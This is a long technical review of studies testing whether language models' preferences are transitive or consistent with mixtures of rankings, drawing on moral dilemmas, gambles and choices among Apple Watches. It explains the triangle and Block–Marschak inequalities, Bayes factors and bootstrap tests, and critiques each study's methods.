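A model with five times as many parameters will usually fit the data better, so the researchers also tested how well each model predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and measured the average squared error of its predicted win rates in the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. In most combinations, the mixture matched or beat both an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and a version with coin tosses. The biggest improvements were on half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

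This is the study's best evidence for some structure beyond a single set of scores. If a model reacted arbitrarily to each pair, or if randomly drawn labels decided the answers, the other pairs would help little in predicting the ones left out. The improvement suggests that at least some of the violations come from patterns that involve the same items across many pairs.

However, the predictions don't favour a mixture over other explanations of this kind. Chawla and colleagues list two others, comparisons along several dimensions and noise correlated between items, but include neither in their baselines. They also leave out a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, which would have about 100 parameters.

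The link between component counts and prediction is also looser than they suggest. They attribute the small or absent improvement on city populations and jokes to the models having nearly one component there. But four of the seven models had effective counts above 2 on city populations, and five had counts above 1.5 on jokes. In those cases, the extra components described the answers used for fitting without helping much to predict new ones.

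### Moral preferences that an average can hide

The components are easiest to interpret for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B had only one, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The researchers fitted the same statistical model to human answers and found three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest resembled Gemma 4 31B's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second ranked children and pregnant women below doctors, executives and other high-status people who were obeying the law. The smallest was unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's ranking.

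Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, had two components that are hard to summarise. One favoured saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The two Gemma models' overall rankings had a correlation of only 0.06.

When different people answer the questions, we expect several rankings. A language model has one set of weights, but Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of authors, and then on feedback from many annotators, could leave it with a "parliament of thoughts". They say the model behaves as if it had several rankings, but make no claim about its internal workings.

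If they are right, an overall ranking could mislead users, who usually see a single answer. A model that protects children in 60% of its answers and executives in the other 40% has a clear average preference, but many users would see the opposite one. The researchers also find that two models can have different overall rankings and still share a component. Some of these matches could be coincidences. Comparing two models with five components each gives 25 pairs, and among 25 pairs of unrelated rankings of 50 items, the highest correlation would typically be nearly 0.3.

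### Denver

Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third among the 50 cities in two components, weighted 29% and 12%, but 41st in the component with the largest weight. Strong stochastic transitivity fails in 13.8% of the triples that include Denver, compared with an average of 5.7% for the task. An appendix gives an overall violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, which is hard to reconcile with 5.7% unless the two rates are defined differently.

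Suppose the model ranks Denver third in 41% of its answers and 41st in the rest, while keeping the other cities in the same order. The city ranked 10th always beats the one ranked 30th, and each of them beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the 10th city to beat Denver every time, so this triple has a deficit of 0.41.

The pattern is almost the same as in the example with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. A model with only one ranking of American cities would produce it if the model were very unsure about Denver's population but fairly sure about the others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they describe the factual components as persistent confusion about specific items. The idea of distinct rankings would add something only if other cities changed position together with Denver. The researchers note that their method can't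 separate several rankings from correlated noise unless it models the correlations explicitly.

### What would confirm the components

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixtures only to answers pooled over all eight versions. The separate tests show that violations occur within a single wording and order, but they don't show that a single version has several components. If a model followed one ranking when it played a comedian and another when it did not, the pooled answers would need two components even though each wording had only one. Pooling can even make a mixture possible when none was possible for the separate versions, as it did for the model that always picks the first option.

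Refitting the mixture to each version would show whether its components survive when the prompt stays the same. The researchers list the lack of independent validation as a limitation and suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. Another test could have a model rank ten pedestrians in a single answer and repeat this in many new conversations. If the model has a status-protecting ranking and a vulnerability-protecting one, the complete rankings should fall into two groups. If it is only unsure about a few pedestrians, most of the ranking should stay the same while those few move up and down.

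## Five models on moral trade-offs: three tests of transitivity

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings without checking whether any mixture could reproduce the choices. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse, then tested whether the choices could come from one ranking of the wrongs or from a mixture of rankings.

The study uses moral questions because a model can give acceptable answers to them without weighing the conflicting values. A model that did weigh them would treat some violations as worse than others, so its choices should fit an ordering. But finding an ordering wouldn't prove that the model weighs values, since a process with no moral content could also produce one.

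### Seven principles, six levels of severity

The dilemmas draw on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into a few universal concerns. The researchers used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six short descriptions of violations from an existing collection, where about 30 people had rated how wrong each one was. They sorted these into six blocks, from most to least severe. In the mildest block, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class (physical care), and a mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better (loyalty).

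Each prompt showed two violations from the same block, labelled "Situation 1" and "Situation 2", and asked for the number of the worse one. The seven violations in a block make 21 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders. A set consists of the 21 choice probabilities for one model, one block and one order, so the study has 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets.

### Reading the probabilities from the first token

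Wasson and colleagues used Song and colleagues' method to get these probabilities without repeated sampling. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model picked a token and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gave "1" a probability of 0.80 and "2" a probability of 0.15, its choice probability for the first situation would be 0.80 / 0.95, or 84%. The rescaling changed little, because the two original probabilities added up to at least 98.4% on average in every model.

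They ran Llama 4 Maverick on their own system, where they could read its logits. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, they used the companies' interfaces, which returned probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They set the temperature to 1 for these four models. Dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the returned probabilities were not sharpened or flattened.

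The method assumes that the first token expresses the model's choice. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes reach different conclusions when allowed to write first, and they had to switch reasoning off in every model that offered it. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model returns them only when its reasoning effort is set to "none". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's developer forum complained that the newer models no longer return token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Repeated sampling may therefore be the only option for many current models.

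### Three tests

A model passes the majority test if the seven violations can be ranked so that, for every pair, the model gives at least half its probability to the order in that ranking. This is the same as weak stochastic transitivity, except in how it treats exact ties.

The 90% test requires the same ranking to have a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.

The set passes the mixture test if some probability distribution over rankings reproduces all 21 choice probabilities. Any set that passes the 90% test also passes the majority test, but it may fail the mixture test.

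### The linear ordering polytope

Mathematicians call the solid shape described earlier the "linear ordering polytope". It contains every mixture of rankings and has one ranking at each corner. For seven options, it has 21 dimensions, one for each pair, and 5,040 corners. The mixture test checks whether a model's choice probabilities lie inside the polytope.

One way to find out is to check every flat face of the shape, since each face corresponds to an inequality. The triangle inequalities are enough for up to five options, a standard result that *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* restates, but *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) reports that they are never enough for more. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj, 2021) lists the faces for six options, which include 40 triangle inequalities and 480 of two more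 complicated types. For seven options, it gives a total of 87,472 faces, of which only 70 are triangle inequalities.

An example with six options shows what the triangle inequalities miss. Call the options a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose a chooser always picks a b over an a with a different number, such as b₁ over a₂, and splits evenly on every other pair. All the triangle inequalities hold. But no mixture of rankings can explain these choices:

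1. Every ranking in the mixture must put each b above the two a's with different numbers.
2. If a ranking put a₁ above b₁ and also a₂ above b₂, it would have to place a₁ above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂, and b₂ above a₁, which is a cycle.
3. At most one a can therefore be above the b with the same number in any ranking, so the probabilities of a₁ over b₁, a₂ over b₂ and a₃ over b₃ can add up to at most 1.
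4. The chooser picks each of these half the time, and the three probabilities add up to 1.5.

With seven options, Wasson and colleagues used a linear program to search for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

### Thirty-six, eight and thirteen passes

The table gives the number of sets, out of 12 for each model, that passed each test.

| Model | Majority | 90% | Mixture |
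|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 60% pass rate on the majority test is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices on 21 pairs fit a ranking. Most of the failures were also small. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 possible triples of violations formed a cycle, whereas a random pattern would contain nearly nine on average.

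GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle among the same three scenarios in both presentation orders, which makes this case especially hard to dismiss as an effect of presentation. The scenarios involve a staff member who talks over the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general who says he would never buy an American product. But the paper's tables give only the direction of each majority, which could be as narrow as 51%.

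All 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the majority test. So no set resembled the choices of the advisor who teaches in a different building each day, which fit a mixture of rankings but form a majority cycle. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when the models' choices are transitive, a single ranking usually explains them, and that there is little evidence that the models sample from several rankings. However, the low pass rate on the mixture test does not show that most sets were far from a mixture.

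### How a decisive ranking can fail the mixture test

Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.99, y over z with probability 0.99, and x over z with probability 0.97. It follows the ranking xyz at least 97% of the time on every pair, so it passes the majority and 90% tests. But it fails the mixture test, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which exceeds the limit of 1. It would pass if it picked x over z with probability 0.98.

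The triangle inequality requires that the share of minority answers for x against z be no larger than the minority shares for the other two pairs combined. Here it is violated, since the share for x against z is 3% and the other two are 1% each. An experimenter who had to estimate these probabilities by sampling would need about 3,000 answers per pair to detect the excess 80% of the time, at the usual 5% false-positive rate.

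A sharply peaked model can fail by much less. If the logit gaps for the three pairs are 10, 10 and 9, the minority probabilities are about 0.005%, 0.005% and 0.012%. The model exceeds the limit by about 0.003 percentage points, but a strict test still counts this as a failure.

At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test, one from Llama 4 and two from GPT-5.2. In those sets, every probability was within 0.1 of what a single ranking would give, so small changes to the probabilities would have been enough to pass. GPT-5.2 produced the same ranking in both orders of the fourth block, with at least 90% on every pair each time, but passed the mixture test in only one of them.

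Wasson and colleagues don't report the size of any violation, so the remaining failures could be near misses or serious contradictions. They write that the linear program allowed a small tolerance for rounding, but the paper has a placeholder symbol instead of the number. Because some failures may be near misses, a mixture could closely describe at least the 13 sets that passed, and possibly more.

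They have published the 60 sets of probabilities, so another researcher could measure the violations. The linear program could find the mixture whose largest error on any pair is as small as possible, instead of only checking whether an exact match exists. This would distinguish an error of 0.003 from an error of 0.2. For single rankings, Cameron and colleagues describe a measure called the degree of linearity, which is the share of the data that agrees with the best ranking. It is 98% for the probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, and 67% for a cycle of three certain choices, although both fail the mixture test.

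The same problem affects the comparison with people. The design follows *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study in which Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues tested 28 people on moral choices. All 28 people's choices were consistent with both the majority and the mixture test, while a test that allowed very few errors did poorly. But researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities, so being consistent with a test means that any violations were small enough to be sampling error. Regenwetter and colleagues had argued in 2011 that a claim of intransitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. The models' tests made no such allowance for sampling error, whereas a person with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 would almost certainly have passed.

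### What happened when the order changed

Swapping the two situations changed the ranking or its transitivity violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Two of the four unchanged cases are the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek repeated, so only two comparisons, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same complete ranking in both orders.

This count treats a swap of two neighbouring principles the same as a near-complete reversal, and the published rankings include both. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders for nine blocks, and in each of these the two rankings disagreed on at most 3 of the 21 pairs. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok did so for five blocks, and their two rankings disagreed on 17 to 20 pairs. In the original order of the fifth block, Gemini ranked lashing a pony with a whip as the worst violation and a coach celebrating with the winning opponents as the least bad. In the reversed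 order, it ranked the coach's celebration as the worst and the lashing as the least bad.

A reversal on 20 of 21 pairs means that the model chose the same position both times on almost every pair. One fixed position bias can't easily explain this, because it would make each model's ranking copy the order in which the researchers listed the principles. If Gemini and Llama 4 saw the same prompts, their rankings in the fifth block should then have been nearly the same, but they differ on four pairs, which is too many for this explanation.

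The favoured position may have varied from pair to pair, or a processing mistake may have credited these models' answers in the reversed order to the wrong situation. Nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake, but the raw token probabilities are public, so readers can check. The mistake would not affect the 36, 8 and 13 passes, because inverting every answer in a set reverses the rankings without creating or removing a contradiction. It would affect the rankings and any average over the two orders.

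In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) independently found that biases in how researchers presented the options had confounded earlier results about models' moral judgments.

### The aggregation artifact

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues did this with each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. All five models except Llama 4 then passed both the majority and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages even though it had failed on all 12 separate sets. No model passed the 90% test.

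On average, all four models that passed ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Wasson and colleagues call the appearance of a shared, stable moral hierarchy an aggregation artifact, because averaging creates a consistency that the separate sets lack.

The artifact follows from the shape of the polytope. The average of points inside it is always inside, so averaging can't turn passes on the mixture test into a failure. But it can turn failures into a pass, because the average of points outside the polytope can fall inside. Suppose a model's probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 in one order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the other. No mixture of rankings can produce either set, but their average is 0.5 on every pair, which an equal mixture of all rankings reproduces. Averaging tends to pull probabilities toward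 one half, and the triangle inequalities all hold whenever every probability is between one third and two thirds.

The majority test can go wrong in both directions. In an example from the paper, the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 fit the ranking xyz, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit yzx, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes the classic version of this problem, Condorcet's paradox, in which voters with transitive preferences produce an intransitive majority. Chawla and colleagues run a similar risk by pooling answers.

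The averages contain some information, because four models from different companies would be unlikely to agree by chance on the first and last of seven principles. But the agreement may reflect the particular vignettes more than the principles. Averaged over the six blocks, the human ratings give the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both produced this order, but with emotional care and liberty swapped. The models may simply have judged the physical-care examples worse than the loyalty examples, as the human raters did in every block.

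The researchers also overstate the gap between averages and separate sets when they write that the average rankings match none of the rankings from individual sets. GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, so the average accurately describes at least some of that model's individual choices.

### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

An earlier study from the same research group had more favourable results. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and five were Chat or Instruct models, which Meta had trained further to answer users. The models chose between gambles from experiments with people, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 or an 8 in 24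 chance of winning $4.75.

The researchers used five sets of five gambles and wrote each question in six formats. They sampled ten single-token answers with the options in each order and pooled the orders, which gave 20 answers per pair and 60,000 in total. They then tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one statistical model predicted the data than another. Here, one model allowed only choice probabilities that met the condition being tested, and the other allowed any. The researchers counted a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

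Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316. Ten of these showed violations of the mixture condition and one showed a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from Chat or Instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that gave the prize with a dollar sign and the chance of winning as a percentage. The mixture account was better supported for nearly all the models, including every base model. Song and colleagues suggest that the Chat and Instruct models' additional training may have caused the violations, though their data can't establish this.

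The good results for base models may partly reflect indecision. With five options, 12% of all sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% fit a mixture of rankings. If every set is equally plausible beforehand, these percentages are the prior probabilities that each condition holds. The Bayes factor is the probability after seeing the data divided by the prior probability, so it can reach at most about 8 for weak stochastic transitivity and 20 for the mixture.

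Strong support for the mixture doesn't show that a model has clear preferences. If a model splits its answers 10 to 10 on every pair, nearly all the probabilities compatible with those answers fit a mixture, so the Bayes factor for the mixture is about 19, close to its maximum. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is 1, which is no evidence either way. A model that always picked the first gamble would get the same results once the researchers pooled the two orders. By contrast, a model that followed one ranking in all 20 answers on every pair would get a Bayes factor of at most about 11 for the mixture. The researchers don't report how evenly the base models' answers split.

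Their sampling procedure also weakens the evidence somewhat. They used the same ten random seeds for every question, so sampling errors on different pairs may be related, whereas this kind of analysis normally treats them as independent. Their appendix also lists one seed twice. If they used that list, two of the 20 answers for each pair were copies of others.

Ten of 300 mixture tests failed in this study, compared with 47 of 60 in the moral one. Moral questions may be harder to answer consistently than questions about gambles, but differences in method could explain much of the gap. The 2025 study pooled the two orders, used five options instead of seven, and counted a failure only when 20 answers per pair gave substantial evidence of one. Under those rules, a triple with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 would almost never have caused a model to fail.

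## Two models choosing among 18 watches: the full random utility test

The earlier experiments either collected few answers per menu or tested only pairs. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) collected 2,000 answers for each of 8,807 menus of two to 18 options. They then measured how far two models' choices were from the nearest mixture of rankings. Neither model's choices fit a mixture. The departures are much too large to be sampling error, but the study doesn't show what caused them.

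### The menus and the prompt

The options were 18 Apple Watches. The researchers used all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash because both were fairly capable and cheap. Each model gave about 17.6 million answers, and the researchers shuffled the order of the watches for every query.

According to the prompt, the model was buying a watch for itself with its own money, not advising somebody else. It had to pick exactly one, even if the watches seemed alike, and reply with only the number of its choice. The sample question pairs a 46 mm Series 11 in jet black for $329 with a 42 mm version in rose gold for $299.

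Forcing a choice should not by itself make a model fail, because random picks among equally attractive watches fit a mixture of rankings.

Chang and colleagues don't say what temperature they used or whether the models reasoned before answering. They also don't report the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* calls completeness. Their main aim was to demonstrate faster algorithms, and they give only overall results, with no figures for individual menus or watches.

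### The Block–Marschak inequalities

Regularity and the triangle inequality are each necessary, but not sufficient, for choices to be consistent with a mixture of rankings. The Block–Marschak inequalities are both necessary and sufficient when the experimenter has asked about every possible menu.

For three options a, b and c, let P(a, abc) be the probability of choosing a from all three, and P(a, ab) the probability of choosing a from just a and b. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, a is chosen from {a, b} when the ranking drawn is abc, acb or cab, and from {a, b, c} only when it is abc or acb. So P(a, ab) − P(a, abc) is the probability of drawing cab, which cannot be negative.

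Option a comes last when it beats neither b nor c. Adding P(a, ab) to P(a, ac) counts twice the rankings in which a beats both, so the probability that a beats at least one is P(a, ab) + P(a, ac) − P(a, abc). Subtracting this from 1 gives the last row of the table.

| Place of a | Rankings | Probability, which must be at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | abc, acb | P(a, abc) |
| Between c and b | cab | P(a, ab) − P(a, abc) |
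| Between b and c | bac | P(a, ac) − P(a, abc) |
| Last | bca, cba | 1 − P(a, ab) − P(a, ac) + P(a, abc) |

The options b and c have four inequalities each as well, which makes 12 in total. The two middle rows are regularity.

Suppose a model picks *a* 90% of the time against *b* and 90% of the time against *c*, but only 70% of the time from all three. The figures for *a* satisfy regularity, because its share falls when the menu grows. But the last row gives 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.7 = −0.1, and a probability can't be negative. With those pairwise rates, a mixture of rankings would have to pick *a* from all three at least 80% of the time.

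In this example, the figures for b and c show the same problem. The model picks each of them 10% of the time against a, but it picks one or the other 30% of the time from the full menu. At least one of them is therefore chosen more often from the larger menu, which violates regularity. With three options and data on every menu, regularity for all three is enough to guarantee that a mixture exists. The last row adds something only if the experimenter has recorded only how often the model picks a.

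With four options, regularity is no longer enough. In the next table, adding an option never raises the share of any other.

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 50% | 50% | | |
| a, b, c | 50% | 20% | 30% | |
| a, b, d | 50% | 20% | | 30% |
| a, b, c, d | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

No mixture of rankings can produce these shares. Adding c to {a, b} takes nothing from a, so every ranking that places a above b must also place a above c. The same reasoning applies to d. Half of the rankings must therefore place a above all three of the others, but the model picks a from the full menu only 20% of the time. The relevant Block–Marschak inequality is

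P(a, ab) − P(a, abc) − P(a, abd) + P(a, abcd) ≥ 0

and here the left-hand side is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. It represents the probability that c and d both rank above a while a ranks above b.

The inequalities for larger sets follow the same pattern. For an option x on a menu D, start with the probability of picking x from D, subtract the probabilities of picking x from each menu that adds one option to D, add those for each menu that adds two, and so on. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, the result is the probability that x ranks above the rest of D and below everything outside it, so it cannot be negative. Block and Marschak showed that every mixture satisfies these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, when data exist for every menu, any choice probabilities that satisfy them can be produced by a mixture.

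### Distance from the polytope

The choice probabilities that mixtures of rankings can produce again form a polytope with a ranking at each corner, now with one coordinate for every option on every menu. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) warns that drawings of this shape oversimplify it, because it can have very many corners and dimensions. The 8,807 watch menus average just over eight watches each, which gives about 73,500 choice probabilities.

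Chang and colleagues measure a model's departure from the polytope by the straight-line distance to its nearest point. Finding that point is called projection. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) uses the same measure for a related kind of choice data. The distance is

d = √( sum of (observed share − nearest allowed probability)² )

where the sum covers every option on every menu. It is zero only if a mixture reproduces the shares exactly.

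For example, the pairwise probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 from earlier exceed the limit in the triangle inequality by 0.1. Spreading the correction equally over the three pairs gives the nearest allowed probabilities, 0.867, 0.867 and 0.733. Each pair has two options, so six probabilities change by 0.033 each, and the distance is √(6 × 0.033²), or about 0.08.

### Why listing the rankings is impractical

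Eighteen watches have about 6.4 quadrillion (18!) possible rankings. Chang and colleagues calculate that even for 13 options compared only in pairs, storing every ranking would take 60.7 gigabytes. By the same calculation, 18 options would need about 122 million gigabytes.

An existing method avoids the full list by starting with a few rankings and finding the best mixture of them. It then looks for another ranking that would reduce the distance, adds it, and repeats. But the search for the next ranking is slow, and the method did not finish processing the watch data within 24 hours. Chang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

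Their algorithms use the Block–Marschak values instead. For n options there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, or about 2.36 million for 18 watches, which is still a lot but far fewer than the number of rankings.

These values can be pictured as flows through a network with a point for every set of watches, from the empty set to the full set of 18. Each step adds one watch, and a complete route adds them from worst to best, so it represents one ranking. A mixture of rankings divides one unit of flow among the routes, and the flow on each step is a Block–Marschak value. With three options, the step from {b} to {a, b} carries the probability of the ranking c, a, b, from best to worst. Many rankings share the same steps, so a computer can find the best route without examining every one. *On Graphical Methods in Stochastic Choice* (Turansick, 2023) had already built a faster test of random utility from the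 rule that flow into each point equals flow out of it.

For the watches, Chang and colleagues worked directly with the inequalities. These need probabilities for all 262,143 possible menus, and the models had seen only about 3% of them. The algorithm treats the missing probabilities as unknowns and fills them in with whatever values bring the fit closest to the data. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve a set of linear equations that link the choice probabilities to the Block–Marschak values.
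2. Replace any negative Block–Marschak values with zero, and separately adjust the choice probabilities so that they sum to 1 on each menu and stay close to the observed shares.
3. Measure how much the results of the first two steps disagree, and use this to correct the next round.

The equations in the first step have a repetitive structure that a graphics processor can exploit. The whole analysis, including 10,000 simulated datasets, took 110 seconds for GPT-6 Luna and 131 seconds for DeepSeek V4 Flash on a workstation with one consumer graphics card.

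### The bootstrap and the boundary

Observed shares nearly always lie at least slightly outside the polytope, as they did in the simulated example with twenty answers per menu. A test therefore needs to establish how large the distance would be if sampling error were the only cause. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed the standard method for data on consumer spending. Applied to a language model, it would work as follows:

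1. Calculate the observed shares, their distance from the polytope and the nearest mixture.
2. Draw a new set of answers for each menu from the real answers, with replacement, and record how much the shares change.
3. Add these changes to the shares that the nearest mixture predicts, and calculate the distance again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of simulated distances that are at least as large as the real one.

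The third step starts from the nearest mixture because the simulation has to describe a model that satisfies the hypothesis. But that mixture lies on the boundary of the polytope, where an ordinary bootstrap can go wrong. Sampling error will push the observed shares over the limit set by an inequality about half the time if the model's true probabilities exactly meet that limit, but almost never if they are well within it. With a finite sample, an experimenter can't tell an exact match from a small gap, and the nearest mixture may by chance sit slightly inside some limits that the true probabilities meet exactly. The simulated shares would then cross those limits too rarely, making the simulated distances too small, and the test would reject too many consistent models.

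The difficulty arises because the distance is zero everywhere inside the boundary and starts to rise outside it, which creates a kink there. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) shows that whether the ordinary bootstrap works depends on whether a function has such kinks.

Kitamura and Stoye solve this by shrinking the polytope slightly in the simulation. They require every ranking to have a small minimum weight, which closes any gaps too small to detect in the data. With 2,000 answers per menu, their suggested rule would spread about 6% of the total weight evenly over all the rankings.

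Chang and colleagues instead use a correction by Hong and Li. They enlarge the resampled changes before adding them to the observed shares, measure how much the distance changes, and scale the result back down. The enlarged changes are bigger than the small gaps that arise by chance. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) points out that the ordinary bootstrap is the special case with no enlargement.

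### What the test found

The table gives the results, along with two conversions of the distance explained below.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the polytope | 13.390 | 7.221 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.942 to 14.836 | 5.453 to 8.988 |
| p-value | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Typical distance per menu | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| Equivalent shift between two watches | 10 points | 5 points |

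The boundary problem hardly matters for results this clear. If a model's true probabilities were inside the polytope, sampling error would have to account for the whole distance between the polytope and the observed shares.

The confidence intervals indicate the size of the sampling error. Chang and colleagues set the half-width of each interval to a distance that covers 95% of the resampled changes in the shares. The half-width was about 1.45 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.77 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The measured distances are about nine and four times as large, respectively.

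### How large the departures are

A test with enough answers will reject almost any real model, because no model is likely to match a mixture of rankings exactly. Here, an average shift of little more than one percentage point per menu could have led to rejection. The p-values are therefore a poor guide to whether the departures matter, and the distance is more informative.

The distance is measured in units of probability, but it adds up errors from all the menus. A study with four times as many menus and the same errors on each would report twice the distance. Dividing by the square root of the number of menus corrects for this:

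13.390 / √8,807 ≈ 0.143

This is the root-mean-square distance per menu. If a model picks one watch ten percentage points more often than in the nearest mixture and another ten points less often, the distance on that menu is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. GPT-6 Luna's result is therefore equivalent to moving ten points from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's to moving about five.

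The same total could come from many small changes within a menu. On a menu of eight watches, a distance of 0.143 could mean that up to 20% of the choices would have to move.

The conversion doesn't give the average error, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. GPT-6 Luna could have the same distance if it fitted a mixture perfectly on 99% of menus but, on the other 90 or so, always picked one watch when the mixture always picked another. The plain average of the distances on individual menus could be as high as 0.143, but in that extreme case it would be only about 0.014. Publishing the error for each menu would show whether the errors are spread across many menus or concentrated in a few.

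Errors of five or ten points could matter to a company that uses a language model to predict market shares, one of the applications that Chang and colleagues mention. They would matter less to somebody who asks a shopping agent for one watch and would be happy with any of several. The test also covers mainly longer menus. Nearly nine tenths of the menus have four or more watches and fewer than 2% are pairs, so the result provides little evidence about whether the models choose consistently between two watches.

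Distance and p-value need to be read together, as another dataset in the same paper shows. Chang and colleagues analysed a pilot study, with 25 options and 301 menus, of choice overload, the idea that people choose differently when they have too many options. The distance was 2.299, or 0.133 per menu, which is close to GPT-6 Luna's figure. But the p-value was 0.139, so the data did not rule out a mixture of rankings. Sampling error could explain the pilot study's departure from such a mixture, but it accounts for only about 1% of GPT-6 Luna's squared distance and 6% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

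### Comparing the two models

The researchers conclude that DeepSeek V4 Flash is closer to stochastic rationality than GPT-6 Luna, a difference significant at the 10% level. The intervals for the two models' distances from stochastic rationality don't overlap, so the distances can be equal only if at least one interval misses the true value. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing, and the researchers add the two chances to get 10%.

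The evidence for a difference is probably stronger than significance at the 10% level would imply. The intervals are deliberately wide, yet they are far apart. If the resampling treated each menu separately, the total sampling error would vary very little between resamples, so 97.5% intervals would be only slightly wider than the published ones. They would almost certainly still not overlap, which would make the difference significant at the 5% level.

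The smaller distance may not mean that DeepSeek V4 Flash is more rational, because making answers more random can reduce the distance without making a model's preferences more coherent. A model that picked a watch at random every time would have a distance of zero, apart from sampling error. Replacing 46% of GPT-6 Luna's answers with random picks would bring its distance down to DeepSeek V4 Flash's or lower.

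DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers do seem to have been more varied. The sampling error in a menu's shares depends on how often two answers to that menu differ. For n answers, the expected squared error is

(1 − Σ p²) / n

where the sum covers the options on the menu and 1 − Σ p² is the probability that two answers name different watches. Working backwards from the widths of the confidence intervals, and again assuming separate resampling for each menu, two answers to the same menu differed a little under half the time for GPT-6 Luna and about 70% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For random picks, the figure would be about 86%. Part of the difference in distance may therefore reflect how random the answers were. If the models ran at different temperatures, or if the same temperature affected them differently, the settings could also have contributed.

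### What shuffling averages away

Shuffling the watches for every query prevents a fixed preference for one position from favouring any particular watch. It also hides that preference, so a model that always picked whichever watch was listed first would pass the test.

The variety in the answers is therefore hard to interpret. Seven watches can appear in 5,040 orders, so on most of the larger menus the 2,000 queries would rarely have repeated one. A model that always gave the same answer to the same ordered list could still have produced a wide spread of choices. Separating the effect of order from the randomness of sampling would require asking about the same ordered list many times.

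Shuffling can't have caused the failures, however. Shuffling each menu gives the same choice probabilities as listing every menu in one fixed order of the 18 watches and averaging over all such orders. If the choices under each fixed order fitted a mixture, their average would too, so each model must fail under at least some fixed orders. Apart from sampling error, its average distance across all fixed orders must be at least as large as its distance for the shuffled data.

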